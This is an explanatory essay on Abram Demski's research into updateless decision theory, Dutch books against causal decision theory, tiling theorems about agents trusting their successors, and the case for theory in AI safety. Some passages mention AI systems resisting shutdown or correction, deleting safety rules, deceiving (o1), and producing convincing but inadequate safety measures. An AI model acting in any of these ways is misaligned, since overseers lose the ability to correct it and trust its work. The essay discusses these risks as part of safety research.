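The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the refusal as dynamic inconsistency, because the same agents might have promised to pay if someone had asked them earlier. An EDT agent would promise at any time before it saw the coin, if it thinks its decision is correlated with Omega's simulation of it. A CDT agent would promise only if asked before Omega scanned it to make the simulation, since a later promise could not affect the scan. Either agent can also decide to pay without using UDT if it thinks it might be the simulated copy.

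Threats that would harm the person who carries them out have a similar structure. If Bob never steals from people who take revenge, Alice benefits from being someone who would take revenge. But once he has stolen from her, taking revenge harms her and gains her nothing.

UDT does not always tell an agent to ignore what it has learned. Demski and colleagues change the puzzle so that the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice flips first. Suppose Omega, after tails, considers only what the agent would have done given the practice flips it actually saw. If those flips put the chance of heads at $q$, paying is worth

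$$-10q + 100(1-q) = 100 - 110q$$

which is positive when $q$ is below 10/11. Nine heads in nine practice flips bring $q$ to exactly 10/11, and after a tenth the agent should refuse. It acts as if it had updated on the flips, because its choice after seeing them has no effect on what it gets after seeing different ones.

Suppose instead that Omega looks at all the practice flips the agent might have seen, adds up the probability that it would pay, and pays out with that probability. The agent's choice after ten heads then also affects its winnings in worlds where it saw something else, so it should pay no matter which flips it sees, as it should with a fair coin.

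### One response or the whole policy

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. For an observation $o$ with available actions $A_o$, the agent's policy $\pi^*$ gives

$$\pi^*(o) := \arg\max_{a \in A_o} E_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big)$$

where $u$ is utility and $p$ is the prior, not the updated probability. This version can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues give an example in which someone asks an agent to press a green or a red button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second try, and asks again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing.

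Let $r$ be the probability the agent gives to its other choice being red. Pressing green is worth $10(1-r)$ and pressing red is worth $5r$, so UDT 1.0 chooses red whenever $r$ is above 2/3. So an agent that expects to choose badly has a reason to do so. The problem disappears if nobody tells the agent which try it is on, because a single response then covers both choices.

In 2010 Dai corrected the fault by choosing from the set $\Pi$ of whole policies:

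$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} E_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big)$$

This version, UDT 1.1, compares all four combinations of buttons and picks green twice. But an agent facing only 20 yes-or-no decisions has more than a million policies to compare. Demski and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a powerful agent that chooses all its responses in one computation, so they still study UDT 1.0.

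### A Dutch book against causal decision theory

Demski has also argued against CDT with a Dutch book, first in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019) and later more rigorously. The bookie needs an action whose causal and evidential expected utilities differ, such as taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

As an invented example, suppose the predictor is perfect and a CDT agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it will take only the closed box. The chance that the box is full is then also 10%. Before the choice, a bookie offers a side bet that counts only if the agent takes the closed box alone. The agent will receive a thousandth of the amount by which its winnings exceed $100,000, or pay a thousandth of any shortfall. If the agent takes only that box, the box will be full and the bet will pay $900. A 10% chance of $900 is worth $90, so the agent pays $20 for the bet.

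While the agent is choosing, the bookie offers it $10 to cancel the bet. The agent now compares causal effects, so it treats the chance of a full box as 10% whatever it does. If it took only the closed box, the bet would average $0.1 \times 900 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$ dollars. If it took both boxes, the bet would not count. Cancelling for $10 looks better either way, so the agent cancels and is down $10 overall.

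The argument works because the agent values the same bet by conditional probability beforehand and by causal probability during the choice. A defender of CDT can reply that an agent certain that it will take both boxes would give taking only one a probability of zero and never buy the bet. Demski agrees that the argument then fails, but thinks realistic agents are rarely certain what they will do.

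One reader objected that if the uncertainty comes from random slips, the agent sells the bet only when its intended choice goes through. The bet was worthless in that case anyway, and it kept its value when the agent slipped. Demski answered that CDT is meant to advise all agents, including those that slip, and would still advise them to accept the losing trades.

Another response is to deny that the two expectations differ. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses the view that deliberating agents should treat their acts as evidentially independent of the past. The bookie could not take money from an agent that held this view both when buying and when selling the bet. In 2019, Demski was unsure how much weight Dutch books should carry here.

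*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) reaches a similar result and also describes a single choice in which a CDT agent willingly accepts an expected loss. Demski thinks the argument shows only that causal and evidential expectations should agree for any action the agent might really take. He doesn't think it favours EDT. Even if the expectations agree, CDT and EDT agents both still refuse to pay Omega.

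### What it means to put an agent into a problem

Demski wrote *Coherent Care* (February 2026) for friends who were not yet convinced of UDT. The essay begins by defining a decision problem. Philosophers usually describe one as a set of beliefs and a list of options, and ask what advice to give. Demski calls this a decision-point. A decision procedure is a rule that picks an action at every decision-point, and he defines a decision problem as something that takes a decision procedure as input. The problem runs the procedure at one or more decision-points, which may include hypothetical ones, and returns a world and a utility. The problem cannot inspect the procedure's source code.

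This definition makes it possible to check whether the beliefs a problem gives an agent match what happens when the agent faces it. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless and the agent would enjoy it. A CDT agent smokes, and many philosophers say an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion.

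Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and 80% of people with it smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. A smoker then has an 80% chance of having the lesion. But a CDT agent smokes whether or not it has the lesion, so its own smoking leaves the chance at 50%. An agent told that the 80% applies to it has been misinformed. Demski concludes that nobody can consistently put a CDT agent into Smoking Lesion.

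Transparent Newcomb seems to have the same defect. Omega shows the agent two transparent boxes. The small one always holds, say, $1,000. Omega puts $1 million in the large one only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the small box. The agent sees that the large box is full. CDT and EDT agents would take both, since the money is in plain view, and a UDT agent leaves the small box. But if Omega is never wrong, an agent that would take both never sees a full large box. (The essay's discussion sometimes calls the large box empty. As a reader pointed out, under this rule an agent that sees it empty should simply take the small box.)

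Demski thinks that Transparent Newcomb is nevertheless a fair test and Smoking Lesion is not. His condition for fairness, observation calibration, requires the agent's probabilities to equal the true probabilities given its observation, for every observation that has some chance of occurring. Transparent Newcomb meets this condition. An agent that would leave the small box sees a full large box, and the box is full. An agent that would take both boxes has no chance of seeing a full large box, so the condition does not apply to that observation. Smoking Lesion fails the condition for CDT because a CDT agent has false beliefs about its own smoking.

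He also considers a stricter condition, subjective-state calibration, which requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate across every occasion when someone consults them, including those that Omega only imagines. Transparent Newcomb violates this condition if the agent would take both boxes, because Omega then consults an agent that believes the box is full when it is not. The agent can avoid this by believing only that the box *appears* full and that the agent itself may exist only in Omega's imagination. With these amounts of money, about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imagined is enough to make leaving the small box worthwhile, even without UDT.

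Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, though he could imagine deciding that the two conditions are equally general. If one accepts observation calibration and judges procedures by their average results, UDT is optimal, so the agent should leave the small box and pay Omega $10.

A commenter on the essay had the opposite intuition about the two problems. In Smoking Lesion the correlation is imperfect, which leaves the agent some room to choose. In Transparent Newcomb a perfect predictor makes it impossible to take both boxes after seeing them full, so the commenter thought that doing so should not count as an option. This objection requires a perfect predictor, but the essay allows for a fallible Omega. If Omega is right 99% of the time, agents that would take both boxes do sometimes see both full, but they average only about $11,000, while agents that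 would leave the small box average about $990,000.

David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, rejected any requirement like calibration. He accepted that Newcomb-type problems cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes self-knowledge. Such an agent would notice its own urge to smoke, and smoking would then give it no further evidence about the lesion. But Lewis thought decision theory should also guide people who know themselves less well. Demski replies that an agent's designer would not add flaws on purpose, and that even agents with poor insight into themselves can learn how they behave. He concedes that calibration is often unrealistic and hopes to replace it with guarantees about learning.

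William MacAskill, another philosopher, offers a way to keep both answers. He thinks betraying the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act, even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. CDT would then be correct about acts and UDT about policies. Demski objects that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice should not make those decisions work against one another.

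These critics have most reason to reject his appeal to average results. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of UDT, Schwarz holds that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is rational even though people who take only one box end up richer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, adds that for almost any two theories, each does better than the other in some cases, and describes a case in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Demski goes beyond comparing two theories and claims that UDT is optimal for a whole class of problems. But in counterfactual mugging, the average includes what the agent would have won if the coin had landed tails, even though the agent knows it landed heads, and the dispute is about whether those winnings should still count. His argument is more convincing as advice to someone building an agent before the coin is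 flipped than as advice to an agent that has already seen the result.

Demski concedes that needing a prior is a real drawback of UDT, since the decision problem does not provide one. A CDT or EDT agent needs only its present beliefs and options, plus causal information for CDT. Because UDT's prior is not given, no single UDT procedure is best for every observation-calibrated problem. It is also unclear what a real agent's prior should be, or which mathematical truths it should already include.

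Demski ends with a possible compromise. An agent might be uncertain about its values as well as about the facts, and might count the way the coin landed as part of its values. It could then refuse to pay Omega because it wants money only in the real world. He says this idea is not fully worked out.

### Can an updateless agent learn?

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless decisions, agrees in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that UDT is exactly right for an agent that only wants the best average result according to its prior. But he expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they coordinate badly and partly because of trapped priors. An agent that never lets evidence change the weight it gives to different possible worlds cannot recover from a bad prior, so it loses much of the benefit of information.

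Demski largely accepts this in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He imagines that Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin flip. Omega would have paid $10,000 a week if the coin had landed the other way. A UDT agent keeps paying forever. Some readers were happy to do the same, and Demski later said that a different example, Lizard World, made the point better.

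In Lizard World, lizards give $60 to any agent whose policy is to act on updated beliefs. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance each to Lizard World and to Earth, where it will face the $10 mugging. A policy of paying Omega is worth half of $45, or $22.50, while a policy of refusing is worth half of $60, or $30. The agent therefore refuses on Earth, even after a lifetime of evidence that it isn't in Lizard World. An agent that acted on its updated beliefs would have stopped caring about the lizards' reward long before.

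One commenter pointed out that other imaginary worlds might reward the opposite behaviour and cancel this out. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior includes many strange worlds.

One remedy he considers is to update late. Let $P_t$ be the agent's fully updated beliefs at time $t$. Under a condition he calls Eventual Learning, the agent applies UDT at time $t$ with the prior $P_{f(t)}$, where $f(t)$ grows without limit but can lag far behind $t$. With $f(t) = t/2$, for example, an agent that saw the coin in week 10 would keep paying until week 20 and then stop. If Omega used a new coin each week, the agent would keep paying, because each new coin is still fair according to its older beliefs. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show what UDT lacks, without claiming that rationality requires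 it.

Another remedy treats the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will ask five times and the agent has $500. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches, rather than the average. Paying twice leaves it with $300 in one branch and $20,500 in the other. Paying three times leaves $200 and $30,500, which gives a slightly smaller product, so the agent pays twice and then refuses. Demski calls this reasoning hand-wavy.

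He mainly argues that people do not know which prior they would endorse. If they built a UDT agent and had narrowed the choice to two priors, they would want the agent to find out which was right and act on the answer. A commenter replied that ordinary UDT already allows this, since its policy can be to investigate first and then act on what it finds.

Demski's answer used an agent that is unsure whether rainbows or puppies are valuable. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. With even odds, finding out and then making the right thing is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth only 50. But suppose that, under each theory of value, what the agent would do in the world where the other theory is true also counts. Always making rainbows then scores 200 if rainbows are valuable and nothing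 otherwise, an average of 100, while finding out still scores 95, so the agent makes rainbows whatever it learns. Demski argues that such theories are hard to exclude from a broad prior, without insisting that they are sensible.

Open-mindedness has a price, because an agent that updates may wish it had committed itself earlier and may change itself accordingly. As one reader argued, an agent can update and gain from information, or stay updateless and keep its earlier commitments, but it cannot do both in the same decision. Demski thought it could still do some of each over a series of decisions. He also pointed out that nobody had yet proved that even a UDT agent would leave itself unchanged. (He and his colleagues published proofs in 2025, under strong assumptions.)

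Another commenter argued that it probably would not. In UDT, as in EDT, an agent takes account of whatever its decision is correlated with, and these correlations can change over time. The choices of a person who programs an AI are probably correlated mostly with those of other people, but a thousand years later the choices of the resulting superintelligence may be correlated mostly with those of other superintelligences. The person would not want it to act on correlations that their own decision does not share, so they would build it to follow a different rule. Demski replied that one could rule this out by assuming that a later action has the same correlations as an earlier decision to force that action. The commenter agreed that this assumption would probably be enough but doubted that it was true in practice, and Demski admitted that it was a big assumption.

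## Trust between agents and the case for theory in AI safety

An agent that would rewrite itself to follow a different decision rule does not trust the decisions it would otherwise make. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another when, given the chance, it does not prefer to modify the other. Whether it does depends on which modifications are possible, since an agent could be content with another's goals and still want to give it more memory. A set of properties "tiles" when an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them over time, so that its earlier selves trust its later ones.

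Tiling matters most obviously for an AI that can alter itself or build other AIs. A rule against harming people gives little protection if the AI has a reason to delete it. A property rarely tiles alone, because whether an agent keeps it depends on the rest of the agent's decision-making, which also has to last.

Demski and colleagues see three other uses. The first is in deciding whether to trust an AI, which depends on whether people would have reason to wish they had built it differently. The second is in modeling corrigibility as an AI's trust in people. A corrigible AI doesn't want to stop, encourage or manipulate someone who comes to change it or shut it down. The third is in using tiling to test the rationality of agents in general, since a decision theory that recommends its own replacement is in a sense inconsistent. CDT fails this test. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem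 makes its prediction, a CDT agent would want to become an agent that takes only the closed box, because the change would cause the predictor to fill that box.

### Why agents that rely on proof could not trust themselves

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling with agents that act only on proof, for example proof that an action is safe. Suppose such an agent wants to build a successor that works the same way. It cannot check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it would like to argue that they will be safe because the successor will act only when it has a proof of safety. This requires proving that whatever the agent's own proof system proves safe really is safe. But by Löb's theorem, the agent can prove "if this action has a proof of safety, it is safe" only for actions it can already prove safe. The agent could approve a successor with a weaker proof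 system, but each generation could then prove less than the one before.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the same year that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that maximises expected utility only has to expect that leaving its successor alone is at least as good as changing it, and needs no proof that the successor will never make a mistake. Armstrong did not prove that any such agent tiles. Demski has since lost interest in the proof-based approach. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a research plan he wrote in late 2024, he said he would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than demand a proof for every action.

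The probabilistic approach had its own difficulty, because an agent needs consistent beliefs about agents like itself. Researchers at MIRI solved this with reflective oracles, which let a program look up the output of any program, including itself. No real computer can do that. Reflective oracles also make trust too easy, because an agent can foresee everything its successor will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle rules this out by requiring a tiling result to cover agents that cannot predict what their successors will do and must rely on general facts about how they decide.

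### Three theorems about updateless agents

Demski and colleagues prove their theorems for an agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT). Some of the agent's actions are self-modifications, which force it to respond to certain observations in certain ways. Each self-modification has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot might only pretend to solder its own circuits.

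The first theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. The theorem assumes that a policy's expected utility depends only on outward behaviour. Some such assumption is necessary, because an environment could give lower utility to agents that don't modify themselves. Under this assumption, every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in one calculation, so it never has to trust a decision made separately.

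UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, so it has to trust its other choices. The second theorem assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good. This assumption fails in the red and green button problem, where an agent that expects to press red the other time will prefer red now. The theorem is again easy to prove but disappointing, because the agent trusts itself only through what Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good.

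The third theorem derives trust from what the agent knows about its decision rule. As an invented example, suppose a robot acts on Monday and again on Tuesday, and expects these utilities:

| | Tuesday: x | Tuesday: y |
|---|---|---|
| **Monday: charge battery** | 2 | 7 |
| **Monday: pretend to solder** | 3 | 6 |

On Monday it could also really solder its circuits, which would force it to do y on Tuesday. The theorem has five assumptions.

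1. *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modification changes exactly one other response, and cannot force a further self-modification.
2. *Fine-Grained Fairness*: soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder and then doing y anyway.
3. *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the robot can suppose that on Tuesday it will do "whichever action belongs to the best pair" without working out which action that is. Its estimate for the best Monday action must then be at least the value of the best pair, here 7.
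4. *Action Coordination*: the robot is certain that the Tuesday action that looks best on its own is also the one in the best pair.
5. *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the robot is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 on Tuesday and take the action that looks best, though it need not know which action that is.

Write $V(a, b)$ for the expected utility of doing $a$ on Monday and $b$ on Tuesday, where $a$ is never a self-modification. Let $B$ stand for the description "the Tuesday action in the best pair" and $B'$ for "the Tuesday action that looks best on its own". Then

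$$
\begin{aligned}
E(u \mid \text{solder}) &= V(\text{pretend}, y) \\
&\le \max_a V(a, y) \\
&\le \max_b \max_a V(a, b) \\
&\le \max_a V(a, B) \\
&= \max_a V(a, B') \\
&= \max_a E(u \mid a)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line applies Fine-Grained Fairness and gives soldering a value of 6. The next two lines let the robot choose a better Monday action and then a better Tuesday action, which raises the value to 7. Faith in Joint Argmax replaces the actual Tuesday action with a description of it. Action Coordination replaces that description with the one UDT 1.0 uses, and Knowledge of Decision Procedure lets the robot drop the description, because the robot knows it will follow the rule. The best ordinary Monday action is therefore worth at least 7, so the robot has no reason to solder. The same argument works for any self-modification the assumptions allow, so UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers one.

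This result satisfies the Vingean principle, because the robot never has to know that it will do y. But Demski and colleagues present all their results as sketches, and they think Faith in Joint Argmax is too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Suppose the robot had not finished comparing x and y, and thought it was equally likely to do either on Tuesday. It would then value both ordinary Monday actions at 4.5 and prefer soldering, which it values at 6. This would be a strange mistake with only two actions to compare, but a real agent may have to compare millions.

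They also admit that the limits on self-modification are severe. They expect to loosen these limits, but not to remove them for an agent that learns from experience, since such an agent will never see all the consequences of permanently changing itself. The proof also needs an agent that can reason about its own probabilities, and the framework they cite for doing this without contradiction is computationally infeasible.

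The theorem places no condition on the utility function, so an agent with harmful goals would have as little reason to modify itself as one with good goals. Results like this could help preserve safety in an AI that is already safe.

*Understanding Trust* also assumes that every self-modification is certain to work. Demski's follow-up, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the sharp line between self-modifications and other actions. The agent may assign any action some chance of disrupting its computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement. Both papers belong to the proceedings of the ILIAD conferences, which are meant to bridge the gap between academia and the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025, *Proceedings of ILIAD*).

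### An updateless agent that is still thinking

A more realistic theorem would cover agents that are still working out what their beliefs imply. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, but UDT fits it badly. UDT acts on the agent's earliest beliefs, and the probabilities a logical inductor assigns early on can be almost anything, so the agent would be keeping commitments it made before thinking about them. Demski and colleagues hope to find conditions under which the agent acts as if it had updated on its later thinking, unless its choice also matters in the cases where its thinking went differently.

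It is also unclear what such an agent observes. UDT needs a set of possible observations with probabilities, but thought alone can change an agent's beliefs. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete list of prices as its observation. However, a sentence stating all of today's prices is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced, so it has no probability.

The researcher Sam Eisenstat proposed Bayesian logical induction, in unpublished work, to supply these missing probabilities. It keeps the inductor's prices for short sentences, apart from some rounding, and adds probabilities for long sentences about future price lists. These must satisfy

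$$P_{n-1}(\phi) = \sum_{Q} P_{n-1}(\text{the list on day } n \text{ is } Q)\; Q[\phi]$$

where $Q[\phi]$ is the price that list $Q$ gives to the sentence $\phi$. This is the rule that a present belief must equal the expected future belief, applied to whole price lists. If the price of $\phi$ is 0.6 today and a list that prices it at 0.8 appears tomorrow, moving to 0.8 is an ordinary Bayesian update on the fact that this is the new list. UDT then has something to count as an observation.

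The condition is still too weak, because it also permits an inductor that is certain tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's and so gives any change a probability of zero. Demski and colleagues suggest further requirements, for example that the expected values of two quantities add up to the expected value of their sum. They conjecture that some set of such requirements will yield a tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

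### From self-trust to trust between people and AI

In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski said he could imagine solving this whole problem without learning much about when people can trust AI. The theory mainly describes agents whose values are completely fixed, whereas people are often unsure what they want. Assistance games, which are existing models of an AI learning a person's values, assume that the person already knows those values. Demski wanted to extend open-minded UDT to AIs that serve people who are unsure of their own values, and he suspected that this would solve corrigibility.

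He also wanted results for one AI that serves many people. Andrew Critch had shown how such an AI could reach outcomes in which nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. That standard still permits very bad outcomes for individuals, such as giving one person all 100 loaves of bread that two people must share. Demski hoped to add some notion of fairness and a guarantee that the result would not be catastrophic by anyone's values.

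According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS, Demski has since put less emphasis on perfecting decision theory and now wants to model something closer to what happens at leading AI companies. His model has two logical inductors that update on what they learn. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, the other represents progress in AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second.

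The two may not share the same concepts. Demski notes in *Coherent Care* that this makes UDT's need for a prior a bigger problem, because a prior assigns probabilities to a fixed set of events and an AI may divide the world into different events. Much of his hope here comes from condensation, another of Eisenstat's theories, which Demski reviewed in *Condensation* in November 2025.

Condensation organises information so that people can answer questions by retrieving little of it. Ordinary data compression instead makes a file as short as possible, which usually leaves it unreadable until someone unpacks all of it. Demski describes an information desk whose clerks fetch every notebook tagged with any of a visitor's questions. The arrangement is judged only by how much text they carry.

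Suppose, with invented numbers, that fluid mechanics needs 50 pages of its own, population dynamics needs 40, and both need the same 30 pages on differential equations. If each subject's notebook includes those 30 pages, the clerk has to handle 150 pages for a visitor who asks about both subjects. Putting differential equations in a separate notebook reduces this to 120, and the total for a visitor who asks about only one subject stays the same. Organising the notebooks well therefore involves picking out differential equations as a concept.

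Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of condensing the same information must approximately correspond to each other. If people and an AI both organised what they knew this well, they could translate between their concepts. Demski thinks this could help researchers interpret neural networks, but he doubts it is a general solution. Some information has no nearly perfect condensation, and the theory leaves out how much computation is needed. He also finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial. One reader was pessimistic about mathematical theories of alignment for similar reasons. The reader complained that they tend to rest on questionable assumptions and leave out something crucial, such as how much computation is needed, and this criticism also applies to the tiling theorems.

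### What Demski thinks theory is for

Demski argues that this work is still worth doing because a safety technique is "only as good as its safety argument". He wants researchers to state their assumptions and connect them rigorously to the conclusion. He does not ask them to prove absolute safety from no assumptions, which is impossible. In another version of his MATS profile, *Abram Demski*, he adds that observation is an especially poor substitute for argument when the subject is intelligent, because an intelligent agent can break an otherwise reliable pattern, often deliberately.

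Demski admits that tiling is far from meeting this standard. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he called it perhaps the best-motivated approach to theoretical AI safety, but thought it had a long way to go before it could offer any advice that was not obvious. He knew of no other past tiling researcher who was still working on it, which he blamed partly on expectations that advanced AI would arrive soon.

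A commenter there hoped for a "pivotal act", in which someone uses a powerful AI once to make the world much safer from other AI. Demski did not rule this out, but he was more optimistic about finding safety criteria and designs that researchers could broadly agree on. These might then reach commercial AI, perhaps through regulation.

### Will the theory come too late?

Demski's partial answer to the problem of time is to guess what advice a finished theory would give and look for machine-learning research that the theory would support. He wrote up some of these ideas in January 2026 and soon found someone interested in testing them. One idea, which he discusses in *All of abramdemski's Comments + Replies*, is to train language models with a label for each author, so that users could ask what a particular person would say, even at another time in their life. A reader objected that the same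 person writes differently in papers, blogs and tweets. Demski would use other labels, such as the date, to capture such differences, though he agreed this was not obviously right.

AI could also speed up the theory itself. Demski complained in the same comments that models were "worse-than-useless" for work on tiling, because they made up proofs that looked good. He feared a larger version of this problem, which he called slop. In one of his stories, a researcher finds a way to make language models apply what they know consistently, but keeps it secret to avoid speeding up AI. Two years later, a model without this improvement invents safety measures that are extremely convincing but inadequate. They become standard, and humanity dies out. Demski concludes that researchers should share methods for reducing slop, even though these would almost surely also make AI more capable.

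The AI researcher Steve Byrnes replied that an AI that produces slop is just a weak AI. He argued that companies will have to fix the weakness on the way to superintelligence, so safety researchers gain nothing by fixing it sooner. Demski answered that such an AI could be very good at a wide range of tasks and then fail suddenly on harder ones. His answer explains how people might come to trust the AI too much, but it does not fully address Byrnes's point about timing.

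In 2025, Demski also asked for evidence that language models had produced novel scientific insights. Cole Wyeth, another researcher, had argued that they had not. Demski expected the answer to be yes, but his own example was a rumour that a model had fixed a chemist's experiment. Others thought the important question was whether models could produce insights reliably.

AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little compute. METR had expected this technology to speed up overall progress significantly, and was puzzled that it had not.

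AI can now do much of the mathematics and computers can check the proofs, which weakens the objection that tiling theory will come too late. But Demski also said new theorems need new concepts. A computer could confirm that Theorem 3 follows from its assumptions without showing whether any real AI satisfies them.

### Does the theory describe trained networks?

UDT 1.0 compares actions by calculating expected utilities, whereas developers train today's AI systems without writing a decision rule into them. Demski thought that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had no coherent overall goal and muddled through. He expected new training methods to change this.

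In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Demski did not find its level of deception very worrying in itself, but thought it was a bad sign for what would happen as developers scaled up the method. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of each answer gives it little reason to acquire intermediate goals. A chess program that learns from the result of a whole game acquires whatever habits help it win, and Demski thought o1 was a step toward that kind of training. A critic pointed out that chess programs had been superhuman for years without becoming power-seeking. Demski's view was that chess is a closed world, while language models interact with the real one.

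OpenAI had also chosen not to train o1's private reasoning to look safe, so that people could inspect it for signs of bad intentions. Demski thought, with very low confidence, that it was right to discourage other companies from copying this, since they had a financial incentive to do little about what they found. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replied that evidence of misalignment from AI systems in real use might persuade people. Demski later posted an updated view after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had proposed using one model to reason and another to write the answer.

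The commenter who raised pivotal acts also questioned whether researchers should study AI that can rewrite itself completely. Current AI learns through a fixed training algorithm, and it might be easier to prove useful things about such systems, even very powerful ones. Demski replied that if nobody understands the algorithm a system has learned, nobody can rule out agents inside it that have their own views about self-improvement. Knowing what training would eventually converge to is not enough, because interesting systems take too long to converge.

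The commenter answered that a good guarantee about the whole system would also show that its parts were too limited to start improving themselves. That would make full self-improvement less urgent to study, but nobody has such a guarantee. The commenter doubted that people could learn to set up training well enough to provide one within two decades.
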